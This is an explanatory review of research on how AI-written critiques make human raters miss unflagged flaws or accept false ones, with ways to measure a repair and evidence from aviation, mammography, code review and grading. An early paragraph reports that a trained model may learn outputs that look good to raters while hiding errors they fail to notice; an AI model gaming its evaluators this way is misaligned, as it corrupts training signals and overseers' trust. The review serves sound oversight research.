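# Safeguards against human raters relying too much on AI critiques

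## What can go wrong when a rater sees an AI critique, and how would a repair be measured?

Companies that build AI language models rely on raters, people who judge the quality of AI outputs by scoring an answer, picking the better of two, or listing what is wrong with one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' scores, then adjust the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of AI help for human fact-checkers, lists model evaluation and monitoring as further uses for raters' judgments.

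Errors that raters overlook can affect a model's training as well as its test results. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how a model may learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors they systematically fail to notice. RLHF works because judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect this advantage to disappear as models improve, until even experienced experts cannot reliably assess the models' outputs.

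A critic is an AI model that writes comments on the flaws in an output, and a critique is the set of comments it shows to a rater. The case for critics is that verifying a flaw is easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with bugs in code.

Raters see the AI's help as a list of comments. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write down everything wrong with a summary, and showed some of them up to eight machine-written comments. These were sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was, which was also displayed. A "use" button copied a comment into the person's own list for editing. McAleese and colleagues went further and pre-filled the contractor's form with the critic's comments on a piece of code, each tied to a quoted passage. The contractor could keep, reword or delete these comments,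 or add new ones.

The rater's screen doesn't show which flaws the critic left out, and there may be many. OpenAI found that its models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, so a short critique is weak evidence that the answer has no flaws.

Suppose a chatbot, asked about the *Titanic*, replies that the ship left Southampton on 10 April 1912, bound for Boston on its second voyage, struck an iceberg late on 14 April and sank early the next morning. The reply has two flaws, since the ship was bound for New York and this was its first voyage. An AI critic corrects Boston to New York in one comment, so the destination is a flagged flaw. In a second comment, the critic wrongly claims that the ship sank on 14 April, not the next morning. This is a false flag, because it reports a flaw that isn't there. Neither comment mentions the voyage number, which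 is an unflagged flaw. A good rater accepts the comment about New York, rejects the one about the date, and finds the error in the voyage number without help.

### Two errors with different causes

Overreliance means following the AI where the rater would have judged better alone, and it can take two forms here. A rater makes an omission error by passing over "second voyage" because no comment mentioned it, and a commission error by marking the date as wrong because a comment said so. The terms come from research on cockpit automation. Skitka measured both kinds of error in a series of experiments with students, reported to NASA in *Automation*.

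In the first experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them.

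Telling people to check may not reduce both commission and omission errors. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned about both kinds of error beforehand, including that they should watch the gauges when the aid was silent. They averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training had no detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all conditions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no detectable effect on either kind of error. The word could not appear when the aid was silent, because there was no instruction to add it to.

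The experiment was small for the number of conditions it crossed, so it could have missed a modest effect on omissions. The mechanism is still plausible. A false flag gives the rater a specific claim to check, and often the passage to check it against. With an unflagged flaw, the rater has no such prompt and has to read the whole output as if there were no critique. A checking step attached to each comment can therefore make raters better at rejecting bad comments without changing how they search for flaws the critique missed. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, make the same distinction for alarms, where compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance is the tendency to do nothing as long as none does.

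Both errors also occur outside aviation. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises earlier findings that software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms helps when it is accurate, but that misses and false alarms both increase when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias, the general tendency behind both errors, in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far users are accountable. This work gives good reason to expect the same problem when raters see written critiques of AI answers, but none of it tested that setting, so it gives little indication of how large the problem would be.

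### Four numbers

Judging a repair takes four measurements:

- *a*, the share of flagged flaws that the rater accepts;
- *u*, the share of unflagged flaws that the rater finds;
- *r*, the share of false flags that the rater rejects;
- the time the rater spends per item.

Omission errors on unflagged flaws lower *u*, and commission errors lower *r*. A low *a* indicates underreliance, where the rater dismisses correct comments. All three measures are needed, because a rater who accepts every comment without reading it scores a perfect *a* but an *r* of zero. A safeguard succeeds if *u* rises towards the level that raters reach without any critique, *a* and *r* do not fall, and the extra time it takes is acceptable.

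The number of real flaws a rater finds is *a* times the number the critic flags plus *u* times the number it doesn't flag. In a hypothetical example, an output has 10 flaws and the critic flags 6. The example assumes that an unaided rater would find half of the flagged flaws and half of the unflagged ones.

| Condition | Of the 6 flagged | Of the 4 unflagged | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
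| Critique alone (*a* = 0.9, *u* = 0.2) | 5.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Safeguard restores *u* to 0.5, *a* holds | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Safeguard restores *u* to 0.5, *a* falls to 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The critique is worth having despite the damage it does, since raters find 6.2 flaws with it and 5 without it. A safeguard that fully repairs the search would add another 1.2, for a total of 7.4. But if it also makes raters warier of the critic in general, and they start dismissing good comments, the total drops to 6.5, which erases three quarters of the added gain. At *a* = 0.7, the safeguard would not increase the number of flaws found.

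A safeguard increases the number of flaws found only if the gain in *u* times the number of unflagged flaws exceeds the loss in *a* times the number flagged. If the critic flags 6 of 10 flaws, raising *u* by 0.3 offsets a fall in *a* of up to 0.2. If a stronger critic flags 9 of the 10, the same rise in *u* offsets a fall of only about 0.03. A safeguard that helps with a mediocre critic can therefore reduce the number of flaws found with a good one, even though its effect on the rater is the same.

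That arithmetic counts every flaw equally, which favors the critic. Raters who see the same critique are likely to miss the same flaws, and McAleese and colleagues caution that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which could degrade training. Unaided raters' misses are more scattered, so pooling raters can recover some of them. One missed security hole may also matter more than several missed nitpicks. Nitpicks complicate *r* as well, because McAleese and colleagues counted them together with invented bugs, although a nitpick may be true. An experimenter has to decide in advance whether dismissing a nitpick counts as an error.

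The table sets the unaided level of *u* at 0.5, the same as for flaws in general, but this may be too high because a critic may miss precisely the flaws that are hard for everyone. If unaided raters find only one in five of those flaws, a *u* of 0.2 is no loss and there is nothing to repair. The comparison therefore has to use the same flaws with and without the critique. In a chest X-ray study, *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, the software found 93% of the distinct lesions and 50% of the obscure ones. At least one human reader detected 12 of the 13 lesions it missed altogether, so the software and the readers did not simply miss the same lesions. Among lesions that readers had first missed, they accepted the software's finding for 74% of the distinct ones and 55% of the obscure ones. An average *a* can therefore hide low acceptance of the comments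 that a rater most needs.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports experimental results close to the invented figures. In the experiment, 120 medical students entered prescriptions in nine scenarios, each containing one dangerous order. They missed the dangerous order in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the dangerous order and flagged a safe one, they missed the danger in 77.8% and wrongly dropped the safe medicine in 64.3%. In the terms used here, *a* was about 0.92, *u* about 0.22 against an unaided 0.51, and *r* about 0.36. The missing alert and the false one always occurred together, so the low *u* has two possible explanations that the experiment can't separate. Students may have trusted the lack of an alert, or some may have stopped looking because they thought the false alert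 had identified the problem.

Research on AI advice already has two standard measures of reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes for tasks where a person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. Relative AI-reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first decision when they were right and the AI was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both ratios alongside simpler measures such as overall accuracy. RAIR is similar to *a*, and RSR to *r*. Neither measures *u* well, because both depend on a first decision, and a rater who never considered the voyage number had made no decision about it that the critic's silence could change.

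### What a single score hides

Most evaluations report a simpler measure than *u*, usually accuracy or agreement with the AI. Both can be high even when *u* has fallen sharply. In the table, the critique raises the total from 5 to 6.2 while the share of unflagged flaws found drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Skitka's first experiment shows the same pattern with real people. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.68. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it announced correctly, but lost about 2 on the events where it was silent and about 4 on those where it gave wrong instructions. The gain outweighed the losses because the aid was usually right. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people can perform well merely by complying with an accurate system, and that this is not appropriate reliance.

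Agreement is a worse measure, because it can fall when the rater improves. With the critique alone, 5.4 of the rater's 6.2 flaws come from the critic's list, or 87%. After a perfect repair, the share drops to 5.4 of 7.4, or 73%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same agreement rate can also go with very different accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final decisions are 100% correct if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% correct if they override it only when it is right.

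AI assistance can also distort the answer key used to measure a repair. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's own. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that combines precision and recall, was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they scored it against an unassisted crowd's. Subjective questions have no settled right answer, so the increase doesn't show how many labels were wrong. But a critic would look better than it is if assisted raters wrote the list of known flaws, because the list would leave out any flaw that both they and the critic missed.

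Some designs make it impossible to measure *u*. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI-written critiques of software agents' runs, had annotators review only the runs in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error, and give feedback on the flagged passages. *Counsel* explains that reviewing the other runs would have meant doing the original, more laborious evaluation, and that it prioritized precision (how many flags are right) over recall (how many flaws get flagged). That choice is sensible for grading comments, but it leaves no way to learn which flaws the critic and the annotators both missed.

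### The comparison that would settle it

A test of a safeguard needs three groups of raters working on the same outputs: one with no critique, one with the critique alone, and one with the critique plus the safeguard. The first group gives the value of *u* without a critique. Comparing it with the second shows how much the critique reduced raters' own searching. Comparing the third with the second shows how much of that searching the safeguard restores, and whether *a* and *r* get worse as a result.

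Skitka's second experiment had no unaided group, so its 1.85 missed events out of six are not enough to determine how many of the misses the aid caused. Leaving out the group that sees the critique without a checklist is just as bad. If raters with both do better than raters with neither, the critique may account for all of the improvement, and the checklist may even have made the raters' judgments worse. Chance differences between groups matter too. Jain and colleagues compared ten assisted conditions. No rater took part in more than one, and the team launched all the studies in a round at the same time so that changes over time would not affect the comparison.

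The experimenter must also know where the flaws are, including those the critic missed. Saunders and colleagues worried that people who see many comments may accept invalid ones, so that a longer list of flaws would look like progress. They asked writers to produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the intended flaw. The same writers then checked whether other people had found it and judged whether the remaining criticisms were valid. Planting flaws gives the denominator for *u*, provided the experimenter also records which of them the critic flagged.

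Estimating *u* takes more data than estimating *a*, because a good critic leaves few unflagged flaws to find. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, distinguishing a *u* of 0.2 from one of 0.5 takes about 40 independent chances per arm to find an unflagged flaw. Distinguishing 0.2 from 0.3, a more realistic change for a partial repair, takes about 300 per arm. Repeated judgments by one rater are not independent, so a study that uses them needs more.

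Each of those chances takes working time. Contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues spent a median of around fifty minutes per example. If a safeguard adds ten minutes to that, five reviews take as long as six did before. A fair test would compare the safeguard's benefit with what a sixth review, or a second rater on one of the five, would have found in the same time.

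## What do critiques add, and do raters stop looking beyond them?

Critiques help raters find flaws, and any safeguard has to preserve that help. In an OpenAI study by Saunders and colleagues, writers produced deliberately misleading summaries. Raters who saw a model's critiques caught the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

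Each question in the experiment had three summaries, one by the model, one by an honest human writer, and one by the same writer trying to mislead. Six raters each judged one of the three summaries, with or without critiques, so nobody saw the same text twice. They had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Seeing critiques made little difference to how long they took.

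Raters with critiques wrote about 50% more criticisms across all three kinds of summary. Minor criticisms increased the most, but major and critical ones rose too. On model-written summaries, aided raters found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unaided raters, and gave lower scores, averaging 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. The extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the aided raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided raters'.

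Another count, of "valid and novel" criticisms, is not evidence for or against narrowing, the tendency of raters to search less outside what the critique flags. Aided raters produced 0.24 of these criticisms per misleading summary and unaided raters 0.18, but the difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. The count also includes criticisms copied from the model's list, because "novel" appears to mean a real flaw that the summary's writer did not already have in mind, whether or not the rater found it alone.

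The overall totals are more suggestive. Aided raters submitted about three criticisms for every two that unaided raters wrote. About two of those three were copied from the model, so raters' own contributions fell by roughly half. Some of that fall is harmless, since raters may click "use" on a listed flaw they would have spotted anyway. The rest could be flaws that nobody looked for, and the totals don't show how much of the fall is of each kind.

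### Raters as filters

In the later OpenAI study of code, McAleese and colleagues compared contractors working alone, contractors working from a critique pre-filled by CriticGPT, and CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on flaws. Other contractors judged whether each set of comments was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive comments than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They did improve accuracy, since their final comments contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's.

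The contractors' edits are consistent with this. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added a new one, so they were filtering the critic's comments more than searching the code themselves.

If raters rarely add to a critique, though, that doesn't prove the critique stopped them from looking further. Contractors working alone caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Someone who doesn't know a library won't add the missing comment about it, with or without a critique.

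CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of such "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem, but it shows that raters were missing real problems that a critique could point out.

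### What stronger critics leave behind

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2024, and critics have improved considerably since. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from the histories of real software projects. Each task is a past code change containing a bug that people later confirmed, and the AI reviewer succeeds if one of its top five comments identifies that bug. On open-source projects, the best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier.

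A critic this good leaves fewer flaws for the rater to find, and those that remain seem to be harder. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that surfaced afterwards, so people and critics share some blind spots. AI reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that can't be diagnosed without looking at code elsewhere in the project. Some AI reviewers believed a misleading description of the change, and a hurried human could make the same mistake. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, which contains more bugs that can't be recognized without knowing the project.

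The benchmark involved no human raters, so it can show what critiques miss but not whether raters look for it. For evidence on that question, Yang and colleagues still rely on a GPT-4 experiment that Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They also cite an industrial study of 4,335 code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each change.

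### Developers who started from an AI review

Tufano and colleagues come closest to a direct test of narrowing. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors, in 12 short programs. They had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review the programs under three conditions. In the manual condition, developers wrote their reviews from scratch. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review and could keep, reword or delete its comments and add new ones. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was machine-made. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

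| Average per review, unless stated | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied to the developer | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
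| Total time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers kept most of what GPT-4 gave them. Tufano and colleagues report an average of 89%, although the averages in their table work out at 81%. Both figures can be right if developers deleted a larger share of the longer reviews. The final reviews were longer than the manual ones and contained about four more issues, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6, so the extra length came mostly from less serious points. The two outside developers' ratings agreed only modestly.

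The GPT-4 reviews already listed 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who finished at 50% had found few of the others. These figures allow a rough estimate of *u*, the share of unflagged flaws that a rater finds. If developers kept 89% of the planted issues that GPT-4 had flagged, those issues make up about 37 of the 50 percentage points. The other 13 points come from the 58% of issues that GPT-4 missed, so *u* is about 0.22. The estimate falls from 0.28 to 0.14 as the assumed share kept rises from 81% to 100%. It is only approximate because the calculation mixes medians with averages.

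Unaided developers found half of all the planted issues, but the published results do not include their rate on the ones that GPT-4 missed. Narrowing is still the likely explanation. A *u* of 0.22 would match the unaided rate on those issues only if unaided developers had found about 89% of the issues that GPT-4 flagged and 22% of the ones it missed. That is possible, but it requires the strong assumption that people and GPT-4 have almost exactly the same strengths and weaknesses.

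The location of the comments supports the same conclusion. Individual developers commented on about as many lines with an AI review as without one. But as a group, those who started from GPT-4's review covered 23% fewer distinct lines, because their comments clustered where GPT-4 had commented. For one Java program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, while three reviewers who started from the AI review raised three such issues. This overlap makes pooling several raters less useful.

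The developers kept working after reading the AI review, adding nearly five issues each. Their reviews took longer on average, although the differences in time were not statistically significant. Their confidence in the finished review barely changed, from 3.5 out of 5 without help to 3.7 with GPT-4's review, so a manager could not have detected a problem from effort and confidence alone.

The sample is too small to settle the size of the effect. In a regression that adjusts for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, the estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero. But the standard error is large enough that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds. If developers found 50% of issues unaided, they could find anywhere from roughly 33% to 67% with the review. The true range is probably wider, because the regression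 has no term for the individual developer and each developer's results are likely to be correlated. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered and ask for replications.

The setting also limits the findings. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, most planted issues made the code harder to maintain without making it fail, and some developers may have had no practice with AI reviewers. The task closely resembles a rater's, because the developers saw written comments attached to passages and were free to keep, drop or add comments. But they were reviewing the code itself and were not asked to score an AI's answer.

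### Cancers that the software did not mark

Radiology provides a clearer comparison, because researchers can choose cases in which they know the machine failed. Computer-aided detection software marks spots on a mammogram that may be cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. The software had put no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged them without it.

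| Correct decisions | With software | Without software | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of those cancers may have been impossible for anyone to see, so Alberdi and colleagues removed six that experienced readers thought undetectable. Recall rates then rose to 33% with the software and 54% without it, and the difference remained highly significant.

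Readers were not randomly assigned to use the software, which weakens the comparison. The researchers ran the unaided group later, to help explain the first group's surprisingly poor results. The aided readers also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped them, and they recalled fewer healthy patients, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Their 9-point deficit on correctly marked cancers is a crude measure of that reluctance. Subtracting it from the deficits in the other rows leaves 16 points for unmarked cancers and only 4 for cancers with misplaced marks. The evidence is therefore fairly good that unmarked films mislead readers but weak for misplaced marks.

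An earlier trial of the same software, with 50 practitioners, found no effect on average performance. Only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases were cancers that the software missed, so any drop in practitioners' performance on those cases would have been hard to see in the average.

Later laboratory studies also find over-reliance, but how the computer's marks are displayed can shift the balance between misses and false alarms. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showing the marks only when participants asked for them, rather than always, cut false alarms from 30% to 17% but raised misses from 26% to 32%.

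### Stopping early, or trusting silence

There are two main explanations for why raters miss errors that the critic left out. A rater may stop searching after finding something to report, or may treat the absence of a comment as evidence that nothing is wrong. In the *Titanic* example, a rater who stops searching corrects Boston to New York, thinks the job is done, and never reaches "second voyage". A rater who relies on the absence of a comment reads "second voyage" and doubts it, but drops the doubt because the critic commented on the rest of the sentence and not on that phrase.

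The explanations lead to different predictions about an empty critique. If raters stop searching after a first find, an empty critique should leave their search unchanged, because it gives them no find. But if raters assume that anything the critique doesn't flag is fine, they should be most likely to miss problems when it flags nothing. Alberdi and colleagues' figures favour the second explanation, since the losses were largest on films with no marks. Skitka's flight simulator results also support it, since students missed events when the automated aid announced nothing.

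Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have cut the search short on unmarked films, or may have seen something doubtful and reinterpreted it as harmless because the software hadn't marked it. Readers were told to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the software's output. If they did, many had already finished a first search when they learned that there were no marks, which makes reinterpretation more plausible. The earlier trial, in which the same people read each case with and without the software, also gives reinterpretation some support. When readers were unsure about a healthy patient without the software, they tended to move towards the correct decision with it, and Alberdi and colleagues think the missing marks reassured them.

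Neither explanation fits the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study very well. They were given long lists of flaws and still added to them, but they worked near the lines that GPT-4 had picked out. Attention may explain this. Patterson and Kunar note that conspicuous marks on a mammogram capture attention, which may make over-reliance worse. A comment tied to a quoted passage could similarly draw the attention of someone reading code or text, though none of these experiments tracked where the developers were looking.

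Reviewers also become less likely to find problems as they go on when no AI is involved. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If the same holds for raters, a critique placed at the top of the screen gets their attention when they are most alert, and they are less alert by the time they reach the unflagged passages. But in another experiment they describe, with 85 participants, seeing earlier reviewers' comments helped people find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

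Stopping early is sometimes right. If one serious error is enough to fail an answer, a rater who has confirmed one can stop looking, because further flaws wouldn't change the mark. But stopping early does harm when the rater has to list every flaw or compare two flawed answers.

Raters also have good reason to trust an answer somewhat more when a critic finds no errors in it. Suppose one answer in five contains a serious error, and a critic reports 72% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. When it reports nothing, the chance of a serious error falls from 20% to about 6.5%. With a critic that catches only 42%, the chance falls to about 13%. A rater with limited time should therefore search less when the first critic reports nothing than when the second does. Raters rely too much on a critic when they cut back their own search more than its record justifies.

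Raters seldom know that record for the output in front of them, and it can change without their noticing. In the earlier trial's case sets, at most a quarter of the unmarked films showed cancer. In Alberdi and colleagues' set, a third did, and the share of cancers that the software missed had roughly doubled to two thirds. The researchers did not warn the readers, so as to observe their ordinary behaviour. Only ten of the twenty readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial. Raters who move from public code to a company's private code, where AI reviewers perform much worse, could also fail to notice the change.

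Warnings sometimes reduce over-reliance, as they should if misplaced trust is part of the cause. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told participants about the benefits or costs of detection software before they began. An ordinary statement had no effect, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, and did so again when cancers were rarer. Their measure of over-reliance combines missed cancers and false alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the warning got participants to search for unmarked cancers again. Skitka's students, who were also trained about both kinds of error, improved only at rejecting wrong instructions.

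### Accepting a verdict that is visibly wrong

People also defer to a machine when they already have all the information they need. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to calculate. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which made the suggested mark three points too harsh, and the rest saw work with only one, which made it three points too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers in each group that a colleague had suggested the mark, and the other half that an AI had.

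When the mark was too harsh and was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the correct one. With the AI label, the distance was about 1.6 points. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference between the two labels was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that an effect of the same size could have gone undetected.

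This is evidence about commission errors, and the AI label accounts for only a small part of them. Teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it. It is unclear how much of that comes from seeing any suggested mark, since no group graded the work without one.

The harsh case resembles a false flag because both lower a score for a fault that isn't there. A critic's job is to report faults, so most of its mistaken comments will push scores down. If raters treat critiques as these teachers treated marks, they will be slowest to correct the kind of mistake that critics make most often.

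The reason the label mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their decision. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. The same researchers have since registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

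## Does it help to judge before seeing the critique?

The Greek teachers saw a suggested mark before they had worked out their own. In independent-first review, the rater first reads the answer alone and submits a list of its flaws, which the software locks. The critique then appears, and the rater reconciles it with the list by accepting or rejecting each of the critic's comments.

In the *Titanic* example, suppose the rater's own list contains only "second voyage". The rater then sees a critique with the correct comment about Boston and the false one about the date, and accepts the first but rejects the second. The final list has two flaws, Boston and the voyage number. The voyage number isn't in the critique, but it stays on the list because the rater can no longer delete it.

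So with a locked list, *u* can't fall below the share of unflagged flaws that the rater found on the first pass. But locking the list doesn't make the first pass thorough, and it also preserves the rater's mistakes. If the rater had wrongly listed the departure date as a flaw, that entry would stay. One compromise is to let raters dispute their own entries and give a reason, while the original list is kept for someone else to check.

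An overall score gives less protection than a list of flaws. Suppose the rater notices "second voyage", gives the answer 5 out of 7, and lowers the score to 4 after reading the comment about Boston. Nobody can tell whether the 4 still takes the voyage number into account. A rater who only has to produce a score may also stop at the first serious flaw. Locking the score would preserve the first judgment but stop the critique from improving it, whereas a rater can still add to a locked list.

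The risk is that raters who have committed to a list become reluctant to add to it. Let *g* be the share of flagged flaws that the rater has already found alone, and *c* the share of the remaining flagged flaws that the rater accepts from the critique. Then

*a* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *c*.

In the earlier hypothetical example, where the critic flags 6 of 10 flaws, *g* is 0.5. If the first pass restores *u* to 0.5, raters find more flaws than with the critique alone as long as *c* is above 0.4. If the critic flags 9 of the 10, *c* must be above about 0.73.

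### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and answered yes or no for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to reveal it and could change their answers. For the answer key, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each image earlier, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it.

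Answering before seeing the AI's flags lowered radiologists' agreement with the AI from 91% to 89% of all possible findings. The gap is small partly because most of these findings were absent and the AI hadn't flagged them, so there was little to disagree about. When the AI did flag a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they answered first.

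The clearest evidence of influence comes from findings just above and just below the 60% confidence threshold for flagging. Of the findings flagged at 60 to 65% confidence, radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 48%, and the others reported 40%. Of the unflagged findings at 55 to 59%, those who saw the output first reported 20%, and the others reported 25%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start seem to have given more weight both to flags and to their absence. The extra influence of flags was mostly on findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

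Fogliato and colleagues also report error rates for the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree on, where the answer key is most reliable. These rates convert directly into *a*, *u* and *r*.

| Share of correct answers | AI shown from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Present and flagged (*a*) | 89% | 92% |
| Present but not flagged (*u*) | 73% | 75% |
| Absent but flagged (*r*) | 59% | 64% |
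| Absent and not flagged | 96% | 94% |

On these findings, having radiologists answer before seeing the AI's output lowered their agreement with it from 96% to 94% when it was right and from 38% to 34% when it was wrong. Radiologists who answered first reported slightly more of the findings that the AI correctly flagged. They agreed less with correct output because they also reported more findings that the AI had not flagged and that were absent according to the answer key.

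All four differences in the table are within one and a half standard errors of zero, so chance could explain any of them. The 2-point gap for *u* has a standard error of about 8. The experiment therefore shows that order changes how much experts follow an AI, but not whether it changes how many of the AI's omissions they catch.

Seeing the AI's output may also have done little harm for judging first to prevent. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards, so their results are close to those of an unaided group. Their *u* was 75%, barely above the 73% for radiologists who could see the AI's output throughout. The form may explain this, since it asked about all 33 findings whether or not the AI had flagged them. A rater who lists flaws in a blank box has no such prompts, so seeing a critique first could narrow their search much more.

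### Holding on to a first answer

Those 70 changes are also evidence on whether people stick to their first judgment. Radiologists added 47 of the findings that the AI had flagged and they had first left out, or about one in ten. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tend to disregard advice that arrives late because reopening a finished decision takes effort.

A low revision rate isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since about half of the AI's flags were wrong. The published error rates imply that the radiologists ended up rejecting around 400 flags, of which at most about 125 pointed to real findings, so most of the rejections were correct. The results don't show how often the radiologists accepted a true flag for something they had missed, which is *c* in the formula.

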